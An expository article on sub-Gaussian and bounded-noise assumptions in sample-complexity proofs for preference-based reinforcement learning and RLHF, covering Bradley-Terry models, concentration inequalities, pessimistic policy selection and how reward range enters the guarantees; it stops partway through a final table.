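# Sub-Gaussian and bounded-noise assumptions in sample-complexity guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning

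## Background on comparisons, noise and tail conditions

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a system from comparisons. Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a reward, a number that scores what the system does, and adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing what to do) until the average reward is high. For many tasks nobody can write down such a reward, but people can still pick the better of two attempts, and preference-based methods infer a reward from many such choices. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. There the two attempts are responses to the same prompt. In games and robotics they are trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions.

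The statistical theory of these methods centers on how many comparisons are enough. The answers depend on assumptions about how much people's choices vary, how far apart rewards can be, and how wrong the learned reward can be in rare cases.

### Fitting a reward and optimising a policy

The first of the standard procedure's two stages is to fit a reward to people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. The developer records each choice as a preference label, 1 if response y is better than response y′ and 0 if it is worse. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language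 model with a final layer that outputs a single score, to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones.

In the policy stage, an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a proxy objective. The true reward is what people want maximised, and the proxy reward is a learned estimate of it. Since the two differ, developers usually keep the policy near a reference policy, which is the model before optimisation. They maximise the average proxy reward minus a penalty of τ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. A larger τ keeps the two policies closer.

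### The Bradley-Terry model and maximum likelihood

To get from labels to rewards, an analyst needs a model of how rewards produce labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y to y′ is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Suppose response A has a true reward of 2 and response B a true reward of 1. The model gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. If the difference in reward were 3, the chance would be 95%, and if it were 5, 99.3%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would again give 73%. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, and the overall level of the reward is arbitrary.

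Maximum likelihood estimation selects the reward under which the recorded labels are most probable. With 100 independent labels on one pair of responses, 73 of them for A, it selects the reward difference at which A wins 73% of the time, which is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 labels favour A, no finite estimate exists, because every increase in the difference makes the labels more probable.

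Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prevent this by restricting the search to rewards that are weighted sums of known features of the prompt and response. The feature vector has norm at most L and the weight vector has norm at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards differ by at most 2LB. The reward range R is the largest possible difference in true reward between two responses. When people compare whole trajectories, the label depends on the total reward of each, so R can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

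Sample complexity is the number of labels that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ is needed because even a large sample of labels can be unrepresentative. "Error" can mean the distance between the estimated and true weights, or the difference in true reward between the best policy and the resulting policy. A small error in the weights does not by itself make the policy good. Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees for both kinds of error.

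### Utility noise and link functions

The logistic formula follows from a random utility model. In this model, a person has a reward in mind for each option, a random disturbance called the utility noise shifts each reward, and the person picks the option with the higher total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that this noise lets the same person answer differently when the same pair comes up again.

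The person's utilities for y and y′ are r(y) + e and r(y′) + e′, where e and e′ are noise. The person prefers y when r(y) + e is greater than r(y′) + e′, that is, when e′ − e is less than r(y) − r(y′). The preference probability is the cumulative distribution function of e′ − e, evaluated at that reward difference. This function, which turns reward differences into probabilities, is called the link function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the distribution function of any symmetric continuous variable can serve as a link function.

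Bradley-Terry corresponds to utility noise with a Gumbel distribution, because the difference of two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale is logistic. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the Gumbel distribution function as exp(−exp(−v)). Normal utility noise gives the Thurstone, or probit, model. Other choices are less common. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) mentions a Cauchy model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), about a method that trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, allows Laplace and Student-t noise.

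The choice of link function matters most when one response is much better than the other. With the standard form of each link and a reward difference of 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150 under the logistic link, one in 16 under the Cauchy link, and one in 3.5 million under the normal link. A label favoring the worse response is therefore far stronger evidence against a large reward difference under the normal link than under the Cauchy link.

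Rewards and utility noise also share a scale. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write the preference probability as a function of the reward difference divided by the noise scale. Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale leaves the distribution of every label unchanged. An upper limit on R therefore limits how decisive people's preferences can be relative to their inconsistency, and has no meaning in absolute units.

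The model can also fail for reasons unrelated to tails. Dong and colleagues give an example in which annotators with different tastes together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that cycle under any noise distribution.

### Sub-Gaussian variables and Hoeffding's lemma

Proofs about sample complexity have to show that averages over a finite sample rarely stray far from their expected values. The usual tool is the moment generating function, the expected value of exp(sX) for a random variable X and a number s. The exponential magnifies large values of X, so the function is small only if large values are very rare. In the definition that Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference*, use, a variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

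E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2) for every real number s.

A mean-zero random variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ. A mean-zero normal variable with variance σ² meets this bound with equality. The bound implies that X exceeds any t > 0 with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The variance proxy can be larger than the variance but never smaller.

By Hoeffding's lemma, if a random variable X takes values only in [a, b], then X − E[X] is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy (b − a)²/4. Subtracting the mean does not change b − a, so the proof can assume that X has mean zero. Since exp(sx) is convex in x, between a and b it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the endpoints. Taking the expectation of this line gives an upper bound on E[exp(sX)] that depends only on s, a and b. As a function of u = s(b − a), the logarithm of this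 bound has value and slope zero at u = 0. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) with q between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is therefore at most u²/8 = s²(b − a)²/8, as the definition requires for the stated proxy.

A preference label lies in [0, 1], so it is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1/4 for every preference probability p. Its actual variance, p(1 − p), equals 1/4 only when p = 1/2.

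Suppose an analyst estimates p for a single pair by averaging n independent labels. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average has variance proxy 1/(4n), so it misses p by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). For an error below 0.05, 738 labels are enough for 95% confidence and 1,521 for 99.9%. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, needs 2,000 and 100,000 labels for the same guarantees. The Hoeffding count grows with log(1/δ) and the Chebyshev count with 1/δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Theorems in this field usually state their results with log(1/δ), which a tail condition makes possible.

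### From bounded variables to finite moments

The table lists tail conditions from strictest to weakest, starting with boundedness and the sub-Gaussian property. K, a and b are positive constants, and "tail" means the probability that the variable's absolute value exceeds t.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | All values lie in a fixed interval | A preference label; a uniform variable |
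| Sub-Gaussian | Tail at most 2exp(−t²/K²) | Normal |
| Sub-exponential | Tail at most 2exp(−t/K) | Laplace; exponential |
| Sub-Weibull with index θ below 1 | Tail at most a·exp(−b·t^θ) | Weibull with shape 1/2 |
| Finite moments only | Averages of powers of the variable are finite up to some order | Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but no finite third absolute moment |

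The differences are large even at moderate distances. At t = 10, exp(−t²/2) is about 2 × 10⁻²², exp(−t) is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and exp(−√t) is about 0.042.

For proofs, the important distinction is between sub-exponential and heavy-tailed variables. An exponential variable with mean μ has a moment generating function that is finite only for s below 1/μ. Zhang and Chen show that the average of independent sub-exponential variables still has a Gaussian-type tail for small deviations and an exponential one for large deviations. A heavy-tailed variable has an upper tail that falls more slowly than every exponential, and its moment generating function is infinite for every positive s, so the argument behind Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Multiplying light-tailed variables can produce a heavy tail. Zhang and Chen also show that a product of d sub-Gaussian variables is sub-Weibull with index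 2/d, and the product of three independent normal variables is already heavy-tailed.

Papers define the tail index in different ways. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the index as in the table, so θ = 2 is sub-Gaussian, θ = 1 is sub-exponential, and smaller values allow heavier tails. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses the inverse, so 1/2 is sub-Gaussian and larger values allow heavier tails. Part of the probability literature also uses "subexponential" for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, nearly the opposite of its meaning here. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) follows the usage in the table: it classes Laplace variables as sub-exponential and calls anything that is not sub-exponential "heavy-tailed".

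### Four quantities that researchers treat as noise

An assumption of "sub-Gaussian noise" can refer to any of four random quantities, only some of which are bounded without a further assumption.

Utility noise is unbounded in the standard models. The most widely used preference model has Gumbel noise, whose upper tail falls like exp(−v), so the noise is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) includes bounded noise, uniform on an interval [a, b], among its cases. With such noise, the better option always wins once the reward difference exceeds b − a.

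The label's deviation from its mean is bounded whatever the distribution of the utility noise. If y wins with probability p, the deviation is 1 − p when the label is 1 and −p when it is 0. Both values lie in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the deviation is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1/4. This holds even for Cauchy utility noise, which has no finite mean, because the label shows only which option the person chose, not the size of the noise. Heavy-tailed utility noise cannot produce an extreme label, but it still changes the link function, and an analyst who uses the wrong link function will estimate the wrong rewards.

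Numerical ratings are bounded only if the rating form limits them. On a scale from 1 to 5, every rating lies in an interval of length 4, which gives a variance proxy of 4. If people report an open-ended quantity, such as the money they would pay for a response, a few enormous answers can dominate the average, and boundedness becomes an assumption. Zhu and colleagues restrict numerical rewards to [0, 1] in the setup of their general decision problem.

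Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, treated as a random variable over responses from the reference policy. Bounded labels do not imply bounded reward error, because labels constrain the reward model on the responses people compared, while reward error also covers responses that nobody compared. With the limits L and B on features and weights, both rewards lie between −LB and LB, so the error cannot exceed 2LB. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) considers bounded rewards unrealistic, because most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any number. A largest error must still exist if the model has a maximum response length, since the number of possible responses is then finite, but this error may be far greater than a typical one, and a guarantee that depends on it may be useless.

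### Two meanings of bounded noise

"Bounded noise" most often means that a random quantity takes values in a fixed interval, as above. In work on classification, it can also mean that labels are wrong less than half the time. Suppose the choice model generates a label, and an error then reverses it with probability η, the flip rate. The noise is bounded in this sense if η stays below a fixed limit less than one half. If the flip rate may vary between questions under such a limit, the noise is called Massart noise.

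The two properties are independent. A recorded label is 0 or 1 at any flip rate, so it is bounded. If y wins with probability p before the flip, a label recorded at flip rate η favours y with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. For the earlier pair, where p = 0.73, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the share of labels favouring A to 64%, which is still a majority. At a flip rate of one half, the share is 50% whatever the rewards are, so the labels carry no information. Above one half, the labels favour the wrong response on average. The variance proxy is 1/4 in all of these cases, and more labels bring the average closer to its expected value, which may differ from p.

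### KL divergence and Rényi divergence

Guarantees for the policy stage also need a measure of how far the optimised policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀. For a fixed prompt, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses y from the optimised policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over π of [log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

With a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(proxy reward/τ), a standard formula that Mroueh also uses. The normalizing constant is the moment generating function of the proxy reward under the reference policy, evaluated at s = 1/τ. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, this constant is infinite for every τ.

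The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, averages a power of the probability ratio over responses from the reference policy:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E over π₀ of [(π(y) / π₀(y))^α]

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α grows. Higher orders penalise large probability ratios more. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, and the optimised policy raises it to one in a hundred while scaling all other responses down equally. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because that response makes up just 1% of the optimised policy's output. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, because it squares the ratio of 10,000.

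## Upper-bound proofs for reward learning and the noise assumptions they use

A sample-complexity proof for reward learning shows that a small error in label frequencies leads to only a small error in rewards. With 738 labels on a single pair of responses, as in the earlier example, the share favouring one response is within 0.05 of its true probability, with 95% confidence. Inverting the logistic function converts that share into an estimated reward difference. If the reward range R is 1, the true difference lies between -1 and 1, where the logistic function has a slope of at least 0.197. If the analyst keeps the estimate in that interval too, its error is at most 0.05/0.197, or about 0.25.

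Real datasets contain many different pairs, often with one label each. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for this case, and their proof uses each assumption at an identifiable step.

### The proof for linear rewards

Let x_i be the features of the first response in comparison i minus those of the second. The true reward difference is then θ\*·x_i, where θ\* is the true weight vector. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂ with error Δ = θ̂ − θ\*. Zhu and colleagues measure the error on the pairs in the dataset:

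‖Δ‖²_Σ = ΔᵀΣΔ = the average of (Δ·x_i)² over the n pairs

Here Σ is the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. The quantity is the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs that people compared. If Σ has an inverse, their Lemma 3.1 guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where d is the number of features, C is a fixed number and the curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the link function over the reward range.

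The proof begins with the loss, the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. Its second derivative at θ is the average of σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The labels do not appear in this expression, so label noise does not affect the curvature. Because the reward is linear and L and B bound the features and weights, every θ·x_i lies between −2LB and 2LB, where the slope is at least γ. The loss at θ̂ therefore lies above its tangent at θ\* by at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. The printed lemma defines γ with LB in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LB, which equals R and is the correct value.

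Next, θ̂ minimises the loss over a set that contains θ\*, so the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ\*. Together with the curvature bound, this gives

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −g·Δ

where g is the gradient of the loss at θ\*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ‖Δ‖_Σ is at most 2/γ times the size of g, measured with the inverse of Σ.

All the randomness is in g, which equals minus the average of V_i x_i. The residual V_i is the label minus the probability of a label of 1 under the true reward. It lies in [−1, 1], and it has mean zero if the Bradley-Terry model and the linear reward are both correct.

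The last step shows that g is small. Its squared size is VᵀMV, where V lists the n residuals and M depends only on the features. M is 1/n times the projection onto a d-dimensional subspace, so only d of the n dimensions of V count. If the residuals are independent and each has variance proxy v, an inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang proved in 2012 bounds VᵀMV with probability at least 1 − δ by

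v · (d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ)) / n

Substituting this into the previous inequality proves the lemma. Independence here means independence once the list of pairs is fixed. An analyst may choose the pairs in any way that does not depend on the labels.

Two techniques handle directions in the weights that comparisons cannot identify. When every response has its own feature, adding a constant to all the weights changes no probability, so Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of normalisation as standard practice. If Σ is still not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add λ times the identity matrix to it, which adds a multiple of λB² to the bound on the squared error. The rate stays the same if λ shrinks like 1/n.

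### What binary labels guarantee without a noise assumption

With binary labels, the sub-Gaussian property used in the last step always holds. Each residual is a label's deviation from its mean, so v is at most 1/4. A theorem about binary labels therefore doesn't need to list "sub-Gaussian label noise" as a condition.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows a label to take any value in [0, 1], rather than only 0 or 1, provided its mean is the Bradley-Terry probability. An expert could record 0.6 for a slight preference, for example. The proof still holds because the residuals remain bounded and average to zero.

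Zhu and colleagues treat rankings similarly, grouping all the residuals from one ranking of K responses into a block. The absolute values in a block sum to at most K, so the block is sub-Gaussian, but the squared-error bound has a factor of K⁴, which they consider loose. Developers often split a ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit those instead. The pairs from one ranking are dependent, but the proof only requires different rankings to be independent, and its bound has no factor of K⁴.

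Only the other conditions can fail. If the link function is wrong or the answers have been corrupted, the labels have the wrong mean, and the gradient at θ\* contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. If rewards can be far apart, γ is exponentially small in R. Bounding the residuals fixes neither failure, so proofs that address them need separate treatment.

The bounds also depend on whether the reward is linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues assume limits on the reward's value, gradient and second derivative, and their bound includes a term that stays positive no matter how many labels are collected. Chen and colleagues remove that term. Their bound goes to zero if the reward gradients on the compared pairs vary in every direction, the parameter set is small enough, the sample is large enough and the second derivatives change smoothly. A neural network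 may not meet these conditions. Checking the first one exactly would require knowing the true parameters, so Chen and colleagues also derive a version in terms of the learned parameters.

### The price of assuming only a finite variance

To see what the sub-Gaussian step contributes, one can repeat the proof without it. Suppose the residuals are independent with mean zero and variance at most 1, and nothing more is known about their tails. The cross terms in VᵀMV then average to zero, and the expected value of VᵀMV is at most the trace of M, which is at most d/n. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

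VᵀMV ≤ d / (δn)

The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the squared error is at most of order d/(δγ²n). The sub-Gaussian property changes how the bound depends on the failure probability δ, but not how it depends on d, n or γ. The table shows the difference for d = 100.

| Failure probability δ | Sub-Gaussian: d + log(1/δ) | Finite variance: d/δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 102 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 10,000 |
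| 0.001 | 107 | 100,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 116 | 1,000,000,000 |

At δ = 0.001, the finite-variance argument requires over 900 times as many labels for the same guarantee. The table leaves out constants. With the explicit inequality above and a variance of at most 1/4, the numerators are about 42 and 25,000, so the ratio is about 600.

The last row applies to algorithms that update their estimate as labels arrive. If an analyst wants 10,000 successive estimates all to be accurate, with a total failure probability of 0.001, each one can be allowed a failure probability of one in ten million. A bound that depends on the logarithm of the failure probability grows only slightly at that level, whereas the finite-variance bound becomes too large to be useful.

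For preference labels the comparison is hypothetical, since a bounded label always has the better guarantee. It matters in practice when people give open-ended numerical ratings and the analyst fits them by least squares. The same algebra applies, with the rating's deviation from its mean as the residual and no factor of γ. If the residuals follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, their variance is 3 but they have no variance proxy, and for d = 100 and δ = 0.001 the Markov numerator is 300,000. For normal residuals with the same variance, the numerator in the sub-Gaussian bound would be about 500.

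Actual errors may be much smaller than the Markov bound allows. With enough ratings and no dominant feature vector, the gradient is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, but finite variance alone does not determine how many ratings are enough. Estimators built for heavy tails can recover a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ, but they have to be used in place of least squares.

### Accurate rewards and a bad policy

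The lemma bounds the average error over the compared pairs, but an optimiser searches over all responses, including those about which the data provide almost no information. Zhu and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.9 how badly the optimiser can do as a result. Their example has one prompt, four actions, ordinary Bradley-Terry labels and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
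|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 times with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 times with a₁, once with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | once with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Action a₄ is the best. The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ reveal the second weight, but the only evidence about the first weight is a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, and the other labels are not extremely one-sided, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. The estimated reward is then higher for a₁ than for a₄, and higher for a₂ than for a₃. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, therefore picks a₁ or a₂ and earns at least 1 less than it would with a₄.

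The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 however large n is. The published proof multiplies 0.26 by the loss of 1 and by 0.5, a lower limit on the probability that the other labels are well balanced. It proves that limit only for n above 500, although the theorem is stated for every n above 1. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with 10 to 500 labels, repeating each sample size 100 times. The mean squared error fell as n grew, but the greedy policy did not become good.

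This is consistent with Lemma 3.1, because an error of 1 in the first weight affects one pair in n and so adds only 1/n to the mean squared error. The labels are bounded and independent, with correct means. The problem is poor coverage, meaning that the compared responses do not adequately span the directions that matter for judging the best policy. A stricter tail condition would not change the outcome, because binary labels already satisfy the strictest one.

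### How pessimism repairs the guarantee

Zhu and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a pessimistic one. They take the set of all weight vectors that the lemma leaves plausible, compute each policy's average reward under the least favourable vector in the set, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best. For linear rewards, up to the limit B on the weights, the worst case equals

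estimated value − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π) − v)‖

where f is the lemma's bound on ‖Δ‖_Σ, φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector and v is a reference vector that the analyst chooses. The penalty is large for policies whose features the comparisons rarely varied.

The proof of their Theorem 3.2 is short. With probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains θ\*, so the chosen policy is at least as good as its worst case. That worst case is at least as high as the worst case for the best policy π\*. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true value of π\* and its own worst case, which gives

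loss ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π\*) − v)‖

The final factor measures the data's coverage of π\* only. The data need not cover bad policies, since the penalty keeps the optimiser away from them. If Σ is not invertible, the theorem uses the same λ correction as the lemma.

In the four-action example, a₃ has zero features, so with v = 0 its worst-case reward is 0. When θ\* is in the plausible set, the worst-case rewards of a₁ and a₂ are no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the pessimistic policy takes a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1. It chooses a₄ once the n − 1 comparisons establish that the second weight is positive.

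The reference vector v prevents a spurious penalty. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, but that weight doesn't affect which action is better, because the first feature adds the same amount to both rewards. The coverage factor for the first action grows without limit as λ goes to zero if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1, 0).

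Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound. Over problems with a coverage factor of at most Λ, every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) for sufficiently large n. Pessimism therefore has the optimal dependence on d, n and coverage. The hard cases in the proof use weight vectors of norm at most 1, so the theorem does not show whether the factor of 1/γ is necessary.

A different objective can make pessimism unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) judge a policy by its average reward minus the KL penalty of weight τ. If rewards lie in [0, 1], the best policy for any candidate reward gives each response between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ) times its reference probability, so it cannot put all its weight on a response that the reference policy almost never produces. They prove that optimising the plain reward estimate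 needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach a penalised value within ε of the best, whereas unpenalised problems need 1/ε².

The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Theorem 3.9 concerns the policy's true reward without a penalty, and the greedy policy puts all its probability on one action. Wu and colleagues' faster rate applies to the penalised objective, and its constant is large when the penalty is weak. Their online bound for general preferences contains the factor exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

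### Online learning and dependent data

In online learning, the algorithm uses earlier labels to choose new pairs. Theorems for this setting usually bound the regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. If regret is proportional to √T, the average shortfall per round falls in proportion to 1/√T.

Choosing pairs adaptively breaks the independence that Zhu and colleagues use, since a later pair carries information about an earlier label. Online proofs rely on the weaker condition that each new label, given everything before it, has the probability that the model assigns to it. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) work with trajectories and combine this condition with a confidence set that Faury and colleagues developed for logistic models. The squared radius of the set contains d times a logarithm of the number of rounds, while the offline bound has d without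 the logarithm. The labels need no additional tail assumption.

The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by exploring the environment and selecting all the trajectory pairs before anyone labels one. People can then label the pairs in parallel, and the labels remain independent given the pairs.

Trajectories add a second source of randomness, because an online algorithm plans with a policy's expected features while people judge the particular trajectories that the policy produces. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls the difference with Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for sums whose bounded terms may depend on earlier terms. This proof therefore uses the bound on trajectory features in a way that the offline proof does not, since the features there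 are fixed.

A proof can also use bounded rewards without involving the link function. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the sum, over rounds, of the KL divergence between the label probabilities under the true reward and under the current estimate. The bound is proportional to the largest reward, r_max, because rewards in that range can change a policy's value by only a limited amount. The linear dependence at this step is much milder than the exponential dependence of 1/γ on r_max.

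Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, replace maximum likelihood with a method close to the single-pair calculation. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supply the rewards it needs. When the remaining candidate rewards disagree about a trajectory, people compare it m times with one fixed trajectory, and the method averages the answers and inverts the link. By Hoeffding's inequality, m is proportional to log(1/δ), up to a complexity factor. Inverting the link adds a factor of 1/α², where α is a lower bound on the link's slope. The m answers must be independent, which is doubtful if the same person answers the same question repeatedly.

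Wang, Liu and Jin also prove that the assumptions of a known link and a positive slope are needed. If the link is unknown, or if the better trajectory always wins, even unlimited labels may not identify the best policy. Suppose three outcomes have rewards 0, x and 1, and people always choose the better of any two. The labels are the same for every x between 0 and 1, but getting x for certain is better than an even chance of 0 or 1 only if x exceeds one half. Some inconsistency in people's choices is necessary because its frequency indicates the size of a reward difference.

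Later theorems broaden the class of reward functions more than they relax the noise model. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace linear features with kernel-based assumptions on rewards and transitions. They still assume one Bradley-Terry label per episode, generated from the difference in total reward, and prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains √T regret for correcting an existing proxy reward, under the same conditions as Pacchiano and colleagues: linear trajectory returns, Bradley-Terry labels, known bounds on weights and features, and known dynamics.

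*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds the variance of the reward error over the trajectories in the data by the excess preference loss divided by 2α_C. The constant α_C converts loss into squared reward error, as γ does for Zhu and colleagues. The proof then uses a coverage factor and the number of steps to turn this into a bound for the target policy. The variance is taken under the data distribution, so it can be small even when errors on rare trajectories are very large.

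### Where the reward range goes

Every theorem above assumes some limit on the rewards or the slope of the link, but the limits are hard to compare because the papers use different notation. Many write κ for 1/γ, and Wang, Liu and Jin write α for the smallest slope. The table translates the main results into γ where the link is Bradley-Terry. H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The table includes *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024), which adds random noise to the learned rewards to encourage exploration, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), which studies the KL-penalised objective.

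| Work | Data | Limit on rewards | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Offline, single responses | R = 2LB | Labels grow as 1/γ² |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Online, trajectories | Weights at most W, trajectory features at most B | Regret grows as 1/γ |
| Zhan and colleagues | Trajectory pairs chosen before labelling | Total reward at most r_max | Labels grow as 1/γ² |
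| Wang, Liu and Jin | Online, single steps or trajectories | Each step in [0, 1] | Labels grow as 1/γ² |
| Wu and Sun | Online, trajectories | Each step in [0, 1], weights at most B | Leading regret term grows as √(1/γ + B²) |
| Wu and colleagues | Online and offline, single responses, KL penalty | Reward in [0, 1] | Factor exp(1/τ) in the online bound for general preferences |
| Wang, Hong and Wang | Online, single responses, KL penalty | Reward in [0, 1] | Factor exp(2/τ)/τ in the bound for numerical rewards |

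The range is easy to overlook in some of these papers. The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives a regret bound without κ, although the detailed theorem multiplies the regret by it. Pacchiano and colleagues also note that B may grow with trajectory length. Wu and Sun require trajectory features to have norm at most 1. They point out that one can always meet this requirement by rescaling the features and multiplying the limit on the weights by H, which moves the range from one constant to another.

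Fixing rewards to [0, 1] hides the bound's dependence on γ, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences, because γ is then about 0.197 for every task and can be absorbed into the constant C. Dividing all rewards by a constant is harmless when a learner observes numerical rewards, but with Bradley-Terry labels, restricting rewards to [0, 1] limits how decisive people's preferences can be. The best response can beat the worst at most 73% of the time, while a pair on which 99% of people agree requires a reward difference of about 4.6.

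The KL-penalised theorems also depend on the reward range. If rewards lie in [0, R], the best policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/τ), so Wu and colleagues' constant becomes exp(R/τ). Wang, Hong and Wang remove a measure of the reward class's complexity from the regret bound, but the exponential factor remains. They find that adding explicit exploration gives a better bound when the penalty is weak.

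Even if the reward at each step is limited to [0, 1], a trajectory's total reward can reach H, and under Bradley-Terry 1/γ is then 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H). A different link can avoid this exponential growth. Wu and Sun mention a linear link, under which the preference probability is (1 + the reward difference)/2. Its slope is one half everywhere, so 1/γ is 2, but it produces valid probabilities only if total rewards differ by at most 1. Zhan and colleagues instead ask people to compare single actions. The number of labels then depends on how much one action can matter under the best policy, which can be far less than the total reward of a trajectory.

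The most general of the recent results is from Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), who prove √T regret for trajectory preferences with broad classes of reward functions in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*. For linear environments their bound is dH√T times the larger of H^(3/2) and 1/κ, up to logarithms, where H is the trajectory length and κ is a problem-dependent constant. They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. However, the bound may still grow exponentially with H. It does if κ is the smallest Bradley-Terry slope and total rewards can differ by H, because 1/κ is then the larger term for every H and grows exponentially.

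## Proofs about large reward gaps and the bounded-reward assumption

The number of labels needed for the guarantee in Zhu and colleagues' estimation theorem grows as 1/γ², where γ is the smallest slope of the link function over the reward range R. Under the Bradley-Terry model, γ equals 1/(2 + e^R + e^−R), which shrinks roughly like e^−R. The number of labels therefore grows roughly like e^(2R), so even a modest reward range can require a very large dataset.

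| Reward range R | Chance that the better response wins at a gap of R | γ | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
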